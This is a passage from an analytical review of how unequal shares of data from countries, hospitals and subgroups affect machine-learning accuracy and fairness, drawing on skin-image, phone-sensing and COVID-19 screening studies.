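Under the scaling law, extra data from any group either helps or makes no difference. Rolf and colleagues found a counterexample in their own skin photos. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed benign lesions. Leaving that study out of the training data raised the AUROC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

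Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) explain such results as a trade-off in *The Data Addition Dilemma*. A second hospital's records enlarge the training set but can also make it less representative of the patients the model is meant for. Even when a second dataset came from the same source as the test data, adding it worsened results for the worst-served group in 43% of the comparisons in *When More is Less* (2023).

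Newer scaling laws, developed mainly for language models, drop the assumption that all outside data are equally useful. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) gives every source its own coefficient, which predicted errors on new mixtures much better than a formula based only on a source's own share. *ATLAS* (2025) adds weights for how much each language helps another. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compares four recent formulas, three of which depend on the shares of all sources. Applied to countries, such a formula could account for Italian data helping Denmark more than Mongolia, but it would have many more parameters, and small countries have little data to estimate them from.

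### When a larger share makes no difference

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of how much a group's share matters. They took models already trained for a task on a random sample and trained them further on eleven equally large versions of a dataset, in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

They used four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photos of skin lesions and online comments. They divided the examples in each dataset in several ways, such as by sex, age or the direction of the X-ray. To measure how a group's share of the training data affected accuracy on that group, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against share. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy rises by about 14 percentage points as the share goes from 0% to 100%.

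Slopes in the three real-world datasets ranged from about 0 to 0.14. The table gives some averages over the two groups in a division, for models in which all layers could change:

| Data and task | Division | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: fluid around the lungs | Front or side view | 0.034 |
| | Over or under 60 | 0.009 |
| | Sex | 0.004 |
| Skin photos: malignant or benign | Source of the images | 0.129 |
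| | Part of the body | 0.082 |
| | Sex | 0.058 |
| Comments: toxic or not | Mentions sexual orientation | 0.094 |
| | Mentions race | 0.037 |
| | Before or after 2017 | 0.013 |

Random divisions gave slopes between −0.010 and 0.008, so the smallest values in the table could be due to chance. Dividing by image source, which is the closest to dividing by site or country, gave the largest slope.

Alloula and colleagues then tested three common explanations for why some groups benefit more than others: that the group was scarce in the original training data, that the model initially did badly on it, or that its labels were unevenly distributed. None of these explained the differences in all three datasets. For example, X-rays of patients with support devices made up only about a fifth of the original data, but increasing their share brought almost no improvement.

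The paper rejects these explanations a little too broadly. Scarcity did not significantly predict the benefit in any dataset, but poor initial accuracy did in the X-rays and the comments, and uneven labels did in the comments. The tests could also have missed moderate effects, because each dataset had only 10 to 22 groups.

### The latent separation hypothesis

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation, before its last layer. Alloula and colleagues propose the latent separation hypothesis, that a group's share of the training data matters when the groups have different representations but matters little when those representations overlap.

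Separation here means the total variation distance between two groups' distributions of representations, which is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. The distance is measured between examples with the same label, such as healthy men and healthy women, so a difference in disease prevalence does not count as separation.

A theorem supports one half of the hypothesis. It makes these assumptions:

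- The task has two labels, and accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each label.
- The representation is fixed, and further training changes only the layer that turns it into a label.
- The two training sets differ only in the groups' shares, and both models face the same test population.
- For each label, the distance between the groups is at most ε.

The accuracies of the two models on group *g* then satisfy

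|Acc₁(g) − Acc₂(g)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

where Acc₁ and Acc₂ are the overall accuracies. The proof rests on the fact that a last layer cannot treat two groups very differently if their representations are nearly the same. Each model's accuracy on a group is therefore within ε of its overall accuracy, and comparing two models doubles the allowance. If ε is 0.05 and the overall accuracies differ by 0.01, changing the groups' shares can change a group's accuracy by at most 0.11.

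The theorem does not show that separated groups must be sensitive to their share. In the example with names, 20% of the real names in country A and 80% of those in country B are unusual, so the distance is 0.6. The limit is then above 1, which rules nothing out, and B's accuracy can change by 60 percentage points.

In experiments on the digit data, models had to tell odd numbers from even ones. Red and green digits had similar representations, and their shares of the training data hardly affected accuracy. The representations of digits below five and digits from five up were about twice as far apart, and accuracy on either group fell sharply as its share shrank. In the three real-world datasets, accuracy also tended to depend more on a group's share when the groups' representations were further apart, including when the team trained models from scratch. In two large models for X-rays, balancing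 the data by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by about three points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

The evidence that separation between groups' representations causes the sensitivity is weaker. A training penalty that pushed these representations together reduced the average slope from 0.010 to zero but also lowered overall accuracy from 79.4% to 73.7%. The slope was already tiny, and the penalty may have destroyed information that extra examples could have improved.

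Separation is also difficult to measure for countries with few examples, where measuring it would be most useful. Estimates of the distance tend to be too high in small samples, so such a country could look more distinctive than it is. In the skin data, which had only 1,000 test images, even random groups seemed to be more than 0.25 apart. The team also averaged distances over single coordinates of the representation, which can miss differences that appear only in combinations of coordinates.

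### Experiments with world regions

Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor*, varied the regions in the training data. They collected 1,816 English-language tweets about poor people and trained a language model to tell whether a tweet expressed prejudice, reported the prejudice of others or did neither. They trained one version on tweets from all regions and another on tweets from only North America and "Other", a group made up mostly of tweets with no known location, because these two groups dominated the tweets the team had originally collected.

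| Region of the test tweets | F1, all regions | F1, dominant regions only | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 0.68 | 0.57 | −11 |
| Africa | 0.63 | 0.56 | −7 |
| Other | 0.61 | 0.55 | −6 |
| Europe | 0.61 | 0.57 | −4 |
| South Asia | 0.67 | 0.63 | −4 |
| North America | 0.67 | 0.64 | −3 |

These are averages over the three labels, weighted by how common each label is. Curto and colleagues conclude that balanced sampling across regions is important, but dropping four regions also made the training set much smaller, since the two remaining groups supplied only 42% of all the tweets. "Other" lost six points, nearly as much as Africa, although its tweets stayed in the training set. Europe and South Asia lost less than that. Only Oceania's loss clearly exceeds what the smaller training set might explain, and part of it could be chance, because the whole dataset has just 229 tweets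 from Oceania.

Photographs give clearer evidence that local examples are especially useful. *GeoDE* (2023) added training images from one of its six world regions at a time. Images from any region raised accuracy in Europe, but they raised it more in the region they came from.

Satellite data suggest that a small local sample can replace a large foreign one. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (2026) tested crop-identification models on continents where they had no training data. Their best F1 scores, averaged equally over crops, were 0.48 and 0.61, far below what local training achieved. Once labeled local fields were available, the foreign model added little. The paper recommends labeling a few tens of fields per crop and training on those.

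## What have studies of phone data from several countries found?

Studies of phone data have tested four ways to handle unequal amounts of data from different countries: training one model for all countries, training a separate model for each, using a model trained in another country, and reducing each country's data to the same size before pooling it.

Most of the evidence comes from a single data collection in late 2020, which used the same app at universities in eight countries. Assi and colleagues used the data from five of the countries to recognize activities, and Mäder and colleagues used the same five to tell whether students were alone. *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models* (Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues, 2022) predicted mood in all eight. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data*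 (Kalpande, Shirke and Lone, 2026) reused the mood data with a different kind of model. Khwaja, Vaid and colleagues had earlier collected their own phone data in five countries to predict personality, in *Modeling Personality vs. Modeling Personalidad* (2019).

| Study | What the model predicts | Countries | People | Largest source | Smallest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assi and colleagues | Twelve activities | 5 | 637 | Italy, 54% of reports | Paraguay, 3% |
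| Mäder and colleagues | Alone or not | 5 | 581 | Italy, 52% of reports | Paraguay, 3% |
| Meegahapola and colleagues | Mood | 8 | 678 | Italy, 46% of reports | India, 1% |
| Kalpande and colleagues | Mood | 6 | 167 | UK, 34% of reports | India, 6% |
| Khwaja and colleagues | Personality traits | 5 | 166 | Spain, 42% of people | Colombia, 13% |

All the studies except the one by Kalpande and colleagues give their main results for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, each fitted to a random part of the data.

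### One model or several

Assi and colleagues report the largest advantage for separate models. Their hybrid models were trained partly on data from the people they were tested on. When trained on one country at a time, these models reached an AUROC of 0.79 in Mongolia, 0.84 in Paraguay, 0.87 in Italy, 0.88 in the UK and 0.89 in Denmark. The hybrid model trained on pooled data reached only 0.71. The researchers suggest that pooling averages over behaviors that differ between countries, so the model represents none of them well.

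Pooling lowered scores much less in the mood study. The app asked students to rate their mood on a five-point scale, and the models predicted whether the mood was negative. Hybrid country-specific models scored between 0.78 in China and 0.98 in Mexico, with a mean of 0.85, and the pooled model scored 0.83.

Meegahapola and colleagues also had the model distinguish three moods (negative, neutral and positive). The country-specific models then scored 0.84 on average, but the paper gives two scores for the pooled model, 0.79 in one table and 0.86 in another, with no difference in method that would explain the gap. Pooling therefore either lowered the score by 0.05 or raised it by 0.02. The paper's discussion uses 0.79.

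Mäder and colleagues found that pooling data across countries lowered performance only slightly. For people whose data were not used in training, the pooled model's AUROC was 0.676, and the average of the country-specific scores, weighted by each country's number of reports, was 0.687. After the team selected the most useful features for each model, the same calculation gives 0.68 and 0.70. The hybrid pooled model reached 0.953, within about 0.03 of every country-specific hybrid model.

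The scores for small countries are very uncertain. The team repeated each experiment ten times with different people in the test:

| Country | People with enough data | AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 221 | 0.666 | 0.019 |
| Mongolia | 138 | 0.738 | 0.062 |
| UK | 53 | 0.635 | 0.045 |
| Paraguay | 24 | 0.720 | 0.128 |
| Denmark | 17 | 0.660 | 0.087 |

Each test used a fifth of the people, about five students in Paraguay and three or four in Denmark. With so few, one unusual student can move the score by several points.

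The pooled score of 0.676 may also make the pooled model look better than it is. Its AUROC compares reports from different countries with each other, and Mongolia supplies half of all "not alone" reports but only about 15% of the "alone" ones. Consider a rule that labels every Mongolian report "not alone" and every other report "alone". For a yes-or-no rule like this, the AUROC is the average of the fractions it gets right in each class:

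(0.85 + 0.50) / 2 ≈ 0.67

The rule almost matches the pooled model, though it uses no information about what any student is doing. Within a single country it would score 0.50, because it gives every report there the same label.

The pooled model could easily have learned to recognize Mongolia, because about 60% of the Mongolian sensor data is missing and the team gave the model markers showing which sensors have missing data, though this doesn't prove that the model used them. Recognizing the country could raise the pooled model's score but not the averages for the separate models, since each country's AUROC compares only reports from that country. The small difference between 0.676 and 0.687 is therefore weak evidence that pooling is harmless. Scores for the pooled model within each country would be much more informative.

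### New people and familiar people

Most of the high scores in these studies come from hybrid models. When tested on new people, the country-specific activity models scored between 0.59 in Paraguay and 0.71 in Italy, well below the hybrid models' range of 0.79 to 0.89.

The difference was even larger in the mood study. For new people, the country-specific models scored 0.51 on average and the pooled model scored 0.52, when guessing gives 0.50. Adding half of the test students' own reports to the training data raised the pooled score to 0.83. Meegahapola and colleagues removed an equal number of other reports at the same time, so the improvement came from including the test students' own reports rather than from having more data.

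A hybrid model may succeed by identifying a student from the surrounding WiFi networks and the apps on the phone, then predicting that student's usual mood without learning how mood affects phone use. Training on reports made shortly before or after the test reports also helps, because a student who is in a bad mood at 3:00 will often still be in one at 3:30. Meegahapola and colleagues chose the training reports at random, so the training set could include such reports. Mäder and colleagues avoided this second problem by training only on the earlier half of each test student's reports, but identifying the student could still help, because one who lives alone will give the same answer in both halves.

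Hybrid tests may also favor separate models for a reason unrelated to countries. An average Danish student supplied about 290 activity reports, which is 4% of the Danish data but only 0.13% of the pooled data, so each student's habits influence the Danish model far more. A hybrid model trained on a random group of 26 students from all five countries might have the same advantage, but none of the studies tested this. Assi and colleagues mention that training on data from the test students helped their pooled model less than the others, as one would expect if pooling had diluted each person's contribution.

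For these reasons, hybrid scores say little about whether Italian data will help a new user in Paraguay.

Kalpande and colleagues report much better results for new people using federated learning, in which each country trains a model on its own data and sends only the parameters to a central server, which combines them. Their model, FedFAP, has a shared part that uses the sensor features available in all six countries and a local part that can also use features available only in some. When the server averages the shared parameters, it weights each country by its number of reports, so the UK counts six times as much as India. The local part never leaves the country, so other countries' data cannot outweigh the country's own data there.

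FedFAP reached an average AUROC of 0.744 in distinguishing three moods:

| Country | FedFAP | Pooled models |
|---|---|---|
| India, Mexico, Paraguay, UK | 0.78 to 0.88 | Mostly below 0.55 |
| Denmark | About 0.65 | Up to about 0.60 |
| China | About 0.52 | Up to about 0.62 |

The comparison gives FedFAP an advantage, because the pooled models could use only the features common to all six countries. FedFAP did worse only in China, which had lost 17 features to missing data, so much of FedFAP's lead in the other countries may come from extra features rather than from how it treats countries. The study also didn't test a separate model for each country, which would have had the same local features, so it is unclear whether sharing anything between countries helped.

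There are other reasons for caution. Meegahapola and colleagues had found no score above 0.62 for new people on the same task in any country. Kalpande and colleagues chose FedFAP's design and length of training by comparing scores on the same kind of test they use for the final result, which tends to inflate the chosen version's score. They also left out Italy and Mongolia, the two countries that caused most of the original imbalance, because some of the sensor data there were missing or corrupted.

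### Countries absent from the training data

The results for new people in unseen countries are more favorable to foreign data than the activity study's own conclusions suggest. Assi and colleagues stress that models do not generalize well to other countries, and compared with the hybrid scores this is true. For someone who has just installed the app, though, the relevant comparison is between models that have seen none of that person's data:

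| Tested in | Local model | Italian model | Model from the four other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.71 | | 0.65 |
| Mongolia | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| UK | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Denmark | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Paraguay | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The Italian model matched the local model in Mongolia and did better than the local models in the other three countries, probably because Italy has much more data. A Danish model for new people trains on about 18 students, which is too few to learn what studying or shopping looks like in general.

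The Italian model also did better everywhere than the model trained on the four other countries. To train the four-country model, the team cut each country's data to the size of the smallest set, which left about 28,000 reports in total. Italy alone has 116,170. A large sample from one country apparently produced a better model than a small, evenly divided sample from four, even for Mongolia and Paraguay.

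These differences are only two to four points, and they are more uncertain than the paper's standard deviations suggest. The standard deviations are 0.001 to 0.006 for the local random forests and exactly 0.000 in every country for another method, AdaBoost. Such small values suggest that the team reran the models on the same division of students instead of making a new division each time. If so, the Danish test always involved the same eight or so students. When Mäder and colleagues changed the students in each run, the standard deviation for Denmark was 0.087.

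Foreign data worked less well for predicting whether students were alone. A model trained in Mongolia scored 0.755 on new people there after feature selection, while the best model from a single foreign country, Italy, scored 0.576. Training on all four other countries gave about 0.63. In Denmark and the UK, the four-country model came within about three points of the local one. Models from nearby countries did not always do better than models from distant ones. In the UK, the Danish model scored 0.519 and the Paraguayan model scored 0.580.

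The importance of local data therefore depends on the task, even within one data collection. Some signs of an activity, such as step counts for walking, are similar everywhere. But being alone is related to living arrangements, and in Mongolia students were with their families in over 60% of reports.

The mood study adds little evidence about unseen countries, because its models barely beat guessing for new people, whichever country's data the models were trained on. When Meegahapola and colleagues added the test students' own data, models from other countries averaged between 0.66 and 0.73 on the two-mood task, compared with 0.78 to 0.98 for models from the students' own country. The Italian model scored 0.78 in the UK and 0.76 in Denmark, but at most 0.70 in the other foreign countries.

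Khwaja and colleagues tested how much it helps to include some people from the test country in the training data. They followed adults in Spain, the UK, Peru, Chile and Colombia for three weeks. Their model predicted whether each person was above or below the median on each of five personality traits, so guessing would be right about half the time. They compared leaving a whole country out of the training data with leaving out random groups of the same size, which kept other people from the same countries in the data.

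| Trait | Accuracy, country left out | Accuracy, country included |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 71% | 74% |
| Agreeableness | 63% | 70% |
| Conscientiousness | 68% | 71% |
| Neuroticism | 72% | 72% |
| Openness | 70% | 69% |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the two tests differed in more than the presence of local people. The second model also received the person's country as an input, and it may have had more training data. The team randomly cut Spain from 69 people to 21 for the first test, while the description suggests that the second used all 166 people.

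The study by Khwaja and colleagues supports only the claim that a pooled model may gain a few points from including some local people. Assi and colleagues, Mäder and colleagues, and Meegahapola and colleagues all cite it as evidence that country-specific models do better than pooled ones, which it doesn't show. The second model, which Khwaja and colleagues call "country-specific", is a pooled model that includes the test country. They did train models on single countries to see which features mattered, but deliberately left those models' accuracy out of the results because most countries had fewer than 30 people.

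A change of activity can also lower a model's performance. *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?* (2025) used wearable sensors to detect anxiety in groups from two countries. Its models reached an AUROC of 0.82 within one anxiety-provoking activity but only 0.61 across activities. If students in two countries spend their days differently, a model trained in one country can fail in the other because the activities differ.

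### Cutting every country to the same size

Two of the studies compared a model trained on all the countries' data with one trained on equal amounts from each country. Assi and colleagues randomly discarded reports until every country had as many as Paraguay, and Meegahapola and colleagues did the same to match India.

| | Activities | Mood, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports before | 216,254 | 329,974 |
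| Reports after | about 35,000 | about 33,900 |
| Share of Italian reports discarded | 94% | 97% |
| Hybrid AUROC before | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Hybrid AUROC after | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Down-sampling lowered both scores slightly. For three moods, the balanced model scored 0.78, a drop of either one point or eight, depending on which of the two published figures for the unbalanced model is right. For new people, the two-mood score barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.53, and neither model could predict their mood.

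Assi and colleagues warn that careless down-sampling causes a "loss of expressiveness and variance". Variance here means variety in the examples, not the part of error that shrinks as data grow. Removing 94% of the Italian reports would also remove many of the less common ways in which Italian students study, shop or rest. Mäder and colleagues raise the same concern and did not train a balanced model.

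One set of results in the activity study shows what may have happened in each country. For its tests on unseen countries, the team also trained hybrid models on data from four countries plus some of the test students' own reports, after cutting every country's data to the same size. The table compares these with hybrid models trained only on uncut local data. The second column shows how much of each country's data is lost when it is cut to the size of Paraguay's.

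| Country | Share of reports discarded | Local data, not cut | All countries, cut to equal size | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 94% | 0.87 | 0.71 | −16 |
| Mongolia | 89% | 0.79 | 0.67 | −12 |
| UK | 65% | 0.88 | 0.78 | −10 |
| Denmark | 6% | 0.89 | 0.86 | −3 |
| Paraguay | 0% | 0.84 | 0.80 | −4 |

The countries that lost the most data also lost the most accuracy, and the authors suggest down-sampling as a cause. Adding foreign data may explain part of the loss, but all five countries had foreign data added, and the loss was small in Denmark and Paraguay. The five scores for the equal mixtures average 0.76, yet the balanced pooled model, which trained on a similar mixture, scored 0.68. The paper does not explain this difference. It may arise because a single AUROC across all countries ranks reports from different countries against each other, which can lower a model's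 score as well as raise it.

### Why these comparisons don't isolate balance

Down-sampling made the countries' shares of the training data equal, but it also removed 84% of the activity reports and 90% of the mood reports. A lower score could therefore mean that equal shares are harmful, or that they help but not enough to make up for the lost data.

Down-sampling changed the test data as well. Meegahapola and colleagues say they used equal numbers from each country "when training and testing models". Assi and colleagues say they evaluated their models on a balanced dataset in one case and an unbalanced one in the other. The scores before and after down-sampling therefore come from different mixtures of students. Italy and Mongolia supply 84% of the reports in the unbalanced activity data and 40% in the balanced data.

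A lower overall score is compatible with a large gain for the smallest country. Here are invented country scores that reproduce the two published results, if one treats the pooled AUROC as a simple average over reports:

| Training data | Italy | Mongolia | UK | Denmark | Paraguay | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Equal numbers | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

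In this invented example, the overall score falls by three points while Paraguay's rises by nine. The first model's overall score weights countries by their original numbers of reports, while the second model's weights them equally. If both scores used equal weights, the first model would score 0.67 and the second would score slightly higher. Other invented scores could show Paraguay losing, and the published results are consistent with either case.

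Meegahapola and colleagues suggest that the unbalanced model scored two points higher partly because it favored Italy and Mongolia, which also dominated its test data.

Their models for single continents give one hint that balancing data across countries can help. They pooled data from China, India and Mongolia, then cut each country's data to the size of India's, which removed about 89% of the reports. For three moods, the hybrid model's AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.76. They attribute the rise to the larger share of Chinese and Indian data in training. The change in the test data probably doesn't explain it, because it reduced the share from Mongolia, which had the highest country-specific score of the three. But a gain of 0.02 is about the size of the standard deviations, and in Europe the same procedure lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.82.

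Khwaja and colleagues found larger gains from balancing men and women. They randomly selected 54 of the 112 men to match the 54 women, and accuracy on agreeableness rose from 70% to 81%, even though the dataset had shrunk by a third. Here too, balancing changed who was in the test data as well as the training data. A model for women only reached 87%, but it used data from just 54 people and started from 284 features, so chance could account for much of the improvement.

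Down-sampling the activity data to about 7,000 reports per country also leaves the number of people unequal. The reports come from 259 Italian students, who supply an average of 27 each, and 42 Paraguayan students, who supply an average of 167. For a model meant to work on new people, the Italian data are probably still more useful because they cover more individuals.

### A comparison that would isolate balance

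A better experiment would begin by setting aside a group of students in each country for testing. These students would supply no training data, every model would face the same ones, and each country would get its own score. With 30% of the students set aside, Paraguay would have roughly 4,900 reports left for training. The team could then train three models, here with approximate numbers of reports:

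| Training set | Italy | Mongolia | UK | Denmark | Paraguay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4,900 | 4,900 | 4,900 | 4,900 | 4,900 | 24,500 |
| Original shares, same total | 13,200 | 7,400 | 2,300 | 800 | 800 | 24,500 |
| All training data | 81,300 | 45,800 | 14,200 | 5,200 | 4,900 | 151,400 |

The first two models train on the same amount of data, so any difference between them comes from the countries' shares. The last two have the same shares and differ only in the amount of data. Comparing the first with the last shows the combined effect of down-sampling, which a developer considering discarding data needs to know. Paraguay has 4,900 reports in both the first and last training sets, so the change in its score would show directly whether the extra data from other countries help or harm it.

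The choice of which reports to discard also affects what the experiment measures. If the team discarded reports at random, nearly all the students would remain in each training set, and the experiment would measure the effect of having fewer reports per person. Removing all the reports from some students would measure the effect of having fewer people, which is probably more relevant to an app that must work for new users.

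With so few students in Denmark and Paraguay, the team would need to repeat the whole procedure with different test groups. It should also compare the models student by student. Some students are much easier to predict than others, so a small country's average score varies widely from one test group to the next. The difference between two models on the same student varies less, because both are tested on the same easy or difficult case. Even so, a test with eight Danes could detect only a large and consistent effect.

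## What happens when one hospital or one rich country supplies most of the patients?

Hospital studies are usually larger than the phone studies, and several report how a shared model performs at its smallest site. They also provide direct evidence that models can identify where their data came from, which the phone studies only suggested.

### How a model comes to recognize the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A neural network trained to identify the source of an X-ray was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia, and NIH supplied about 80% of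 those without it. A rule that uses only the source, labeling every Mount Sinai patient as having pneumonia and every NIH patient as not having it, should therefore have an AUROC of about (0.91 + 0.80) / 2 ≈ 0.86. It scored 0.861 on the test data.

A pneumonia model trained on data from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on the mixed test set, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Models trained and tested on a single source scored 0.802 for Mount Sinai and 0.750 for NIH. Pooling therefore made little difference within either source, and most of the apparent gain came from comparing patients across them.

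Zech and colleagues then built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two sources and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. A model trained with pneumonia roughly ten times as common in one source as in the other did better on new patients from those sources than a model trained on equal rates, but it did no better on patients in Indiana.

Blood tests and vital signs can also reveal the hospital. Yang, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries*, describe several causes in their data from England and from the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City:

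- **Equipment and routine:** The Vietnamese hospital uses non-digital thermometers under the arm, which give less detailed readings. Busy staff may count breaths carefully only when a patient looks unwell.
- **Coding:** Its records describe COVID-19 in many ways, such as "COVID-19 pneumonia" and "SARS-COV-2 Infection", which the researchers had to merge into one label.
- **Patient mix:** It specializes in infectious diseases and took severe COVID-19 cases from other hospitals, while the English data cover emergency departments.
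- **Testing policy:** English hospitals did not test everyone in the first wave, so the researchers took Oxford's uninfected training patients from before the pandemic. Any change in Oxford's equipment or routines since then could therefore look like a sign of infection.

In microscope images of tumors, the main clue is how each laboratory stains its tissue. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models that turn such images into lists of numbers. For each image they found the 50 most similar images according to the model, then calculated

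robustness index = neighbors with the same cancer type / neighbors from the same medical center

Only one model had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's output identified the center 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time. When a classifier based on similar images chose the wrong cancer, the closest image of that cancer came from the patient's own center in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

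*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* found that models could still identify the hospital after the colors were corrected. *Biased data, biased AI* found that a network trained only to classify cancer subtypes had also learned to identify the hospital.

A model that can identify the hospital does not necessarily depend on that ability. In the study of histology signatures, testing on new hospitals barely lowered accuracy for traits clearly visible in the tissue, such as tumor grade. Accuracy fell more for harder predictions, such as survival in some cancers. There is a similar contrast in brain scans. In *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism*, the site alone predicted attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with 66.0% accuracy, almost as well as the scans did (67.4%). For autism, the site alone reached 55.0%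 and the scans 64.3%.

### Training a model to ignore the hospital

Two studies from 2023 tried to make a COVID-19 screening model treat patients from four English hospital groups alike. The model uses blood tests and vital signs taken on arrival to predict whether a patient is infected.

Both studies measure fairness by equalized odds, which requires two rates to be the same at every hospital: the true positive rate (also called recall or sensitivity) and the false positive rate (the share of uninfected patients the model flags). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each rate across hospitals, which is zero if the rate is the same at all of them.

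Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, trained on 150,304 cases. Oxford supplied 73.8% of them, Portsmouth 20.1%, Birmingham 5.5% and Bedfordshire 0.6%. Only 2.8% of all cases were positive. Their method trains two networks against each other:

1. The predictor receives a patient's results and estimates the probability of COVID-19.
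2. The adversary receives that probability and the patient's true infection status, and tries to guess the hospital.
3. The adversary learns to guess better, while the predictor learns to predict COVID-19 accurately and make the adversary guess badly.
4. After training, the researchers choose a threshold aimed at detecting 90% of infected patients.

If L_P is the predictor's error and L_A is the adversary's, the predictor minimizes

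L = L_P + L_P / L_A − α L_A

The number α sets the weight given to hiding the hospital. The middle term is a correction for the start of training. If the adversary guesses well at first, L_A is small and the term is large, which pushes the predictor to hide the hospital. The term shrinks as the adversary's guesses get worse.

The method reduced accuracy very little. AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.902, and specificity, the share of uninfected patients the model clears, fell from 76.0% to 75.8%. But the method also improved fairness only slightly. The standard deviation of true positive rates fell from 0.0200 to 0.0173, and that of false positive rates fell from 0.0529 to 0.0480. Only about 30 of Bedfordshire's 247 test patients were infected, so detecting one more or one fewer changes its true positive rate by three percentage points. That can shift the standard deviation by more than the whole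 improvement.

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. They left out the pre-pandemic patients, so Portsmouth became the largest source, with about half of the data, and Bedfordshire supplied 1.6%. The training works as follows:

1. The program sees one patient's results and answers "positive" or "negative".
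2. A correct answer earns a reward that is larger for hospitals with fewer patients. A correct answer for a Bedfordshire patient earns about 32 times as much as one for a Portsmouth patient.
3. A wrong answer brings a penalty that is larger for the rarer label. Missing an infected patient costs about 13 times as much as a false alarm, whichever hospital the patient attended.
4. Missing an infected patient also ends the round, so the program loses the chance to earn further rewards.
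5. A neural network learns to estimate the total reward that each answer will bring, and the program increasingly gives the answer with the higher estimate.

The researchers compared this with the adversarial method, an ordinary neural network and XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees:

| Model | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | SD, true positive rate | SD, false positive rate |
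|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.891 | 87.9% | 67.6% | 0.022 | 0.065 |
| Adversarial | 0.882 | 88.2% | 64.2% | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.879 | 88.7% | 62.2% | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| XGBoost | 0.900 | 87.5% | 72.0% | 0.024 | 0.057 |
| XGBoost, weighted by hospital | 0.901 | 89.2% | 68.1% | 0.014 | 0.057 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most even rates, but its AUROC was 0.012 lower than the ordinary network's and 0.021 lower than XGBoost's. In a test set of 13,529 uninfected and 1,056 infected patients, it found about eight more infections than the ordinary network and raised about 730 more false alarms.

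The spread in false positive rates shrank while the average rate rose from 32% to 38%. The smaller spread could mean that Bedfordshire's patients did better or that patients elsewhere did worse, and a standard deviation can't distinguish the two. Giving patients from small hospitals more weight in XGBoost made true positive rates almost as even without lowering AUROC.

### One Vietnamese hospital among four English ones

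In their 2024 study, Yang and colleagues added Ho Chi Minh City to the same four English groups:

| Source | Training patients | Share | COVID-19 prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 22,737 | 53.6% | 5.3% |
| Oxford | 11,676 | 27.5% | about 5%, set by the researchers |
| Birmingham | 6,175 | 14.6% | 4.3% |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 1,092 | 2.6% | 74.7% |
| Bedfordshire | 705 | 1.7% | 12.2% |

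Vietnam supplied 2.6% of all patients, about 28% of the infected patients and 0.7% of the uninfected ones. A model that recognizes the hospital can therefore do well on the training data by labeling nearly every Vietnamese patient positive.

The models used 19 measurements available in both England and Vietnam. Breathing rate and temperature differed most between the two countries, so the team also trained networks without them. They chose one threshold for all five sources, again aiming for 90% sensitivity, using a validation set in which Oxford supplied 69% of the patients.

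| Model | AUROC, all | AUROC, Vietnam | Sensitivity, Vietnam | Specificity, Vietnam | SD, true positive rate | SD, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.876 | 0.836 | 98.9% | 15.9% | 0.086 | 0.264 |
| Ordinary network | 0.866 | 0.723 | 97.1% | 17.0% | 0.075 | 0.246 |
| Without breathing rate | 0.839 | 0.694 | 93.1% | 20.5% | 0.052 | 0.196 |
| Without temperature | 0.863 | 0.768 | 95.7% | 21.6% | 0.070 | 0.226 |
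| Without either | 0.837 | 0.677 | 91.7% | 21.6% | 0.053 | 0.186 |
| Adversarial | 0.852 | 0.757 | 93.8% | 22.7% | 0.074 | 0.227 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.858 | 0.781 | 94.2% | 23.9% | 0.056 | 0.204 |

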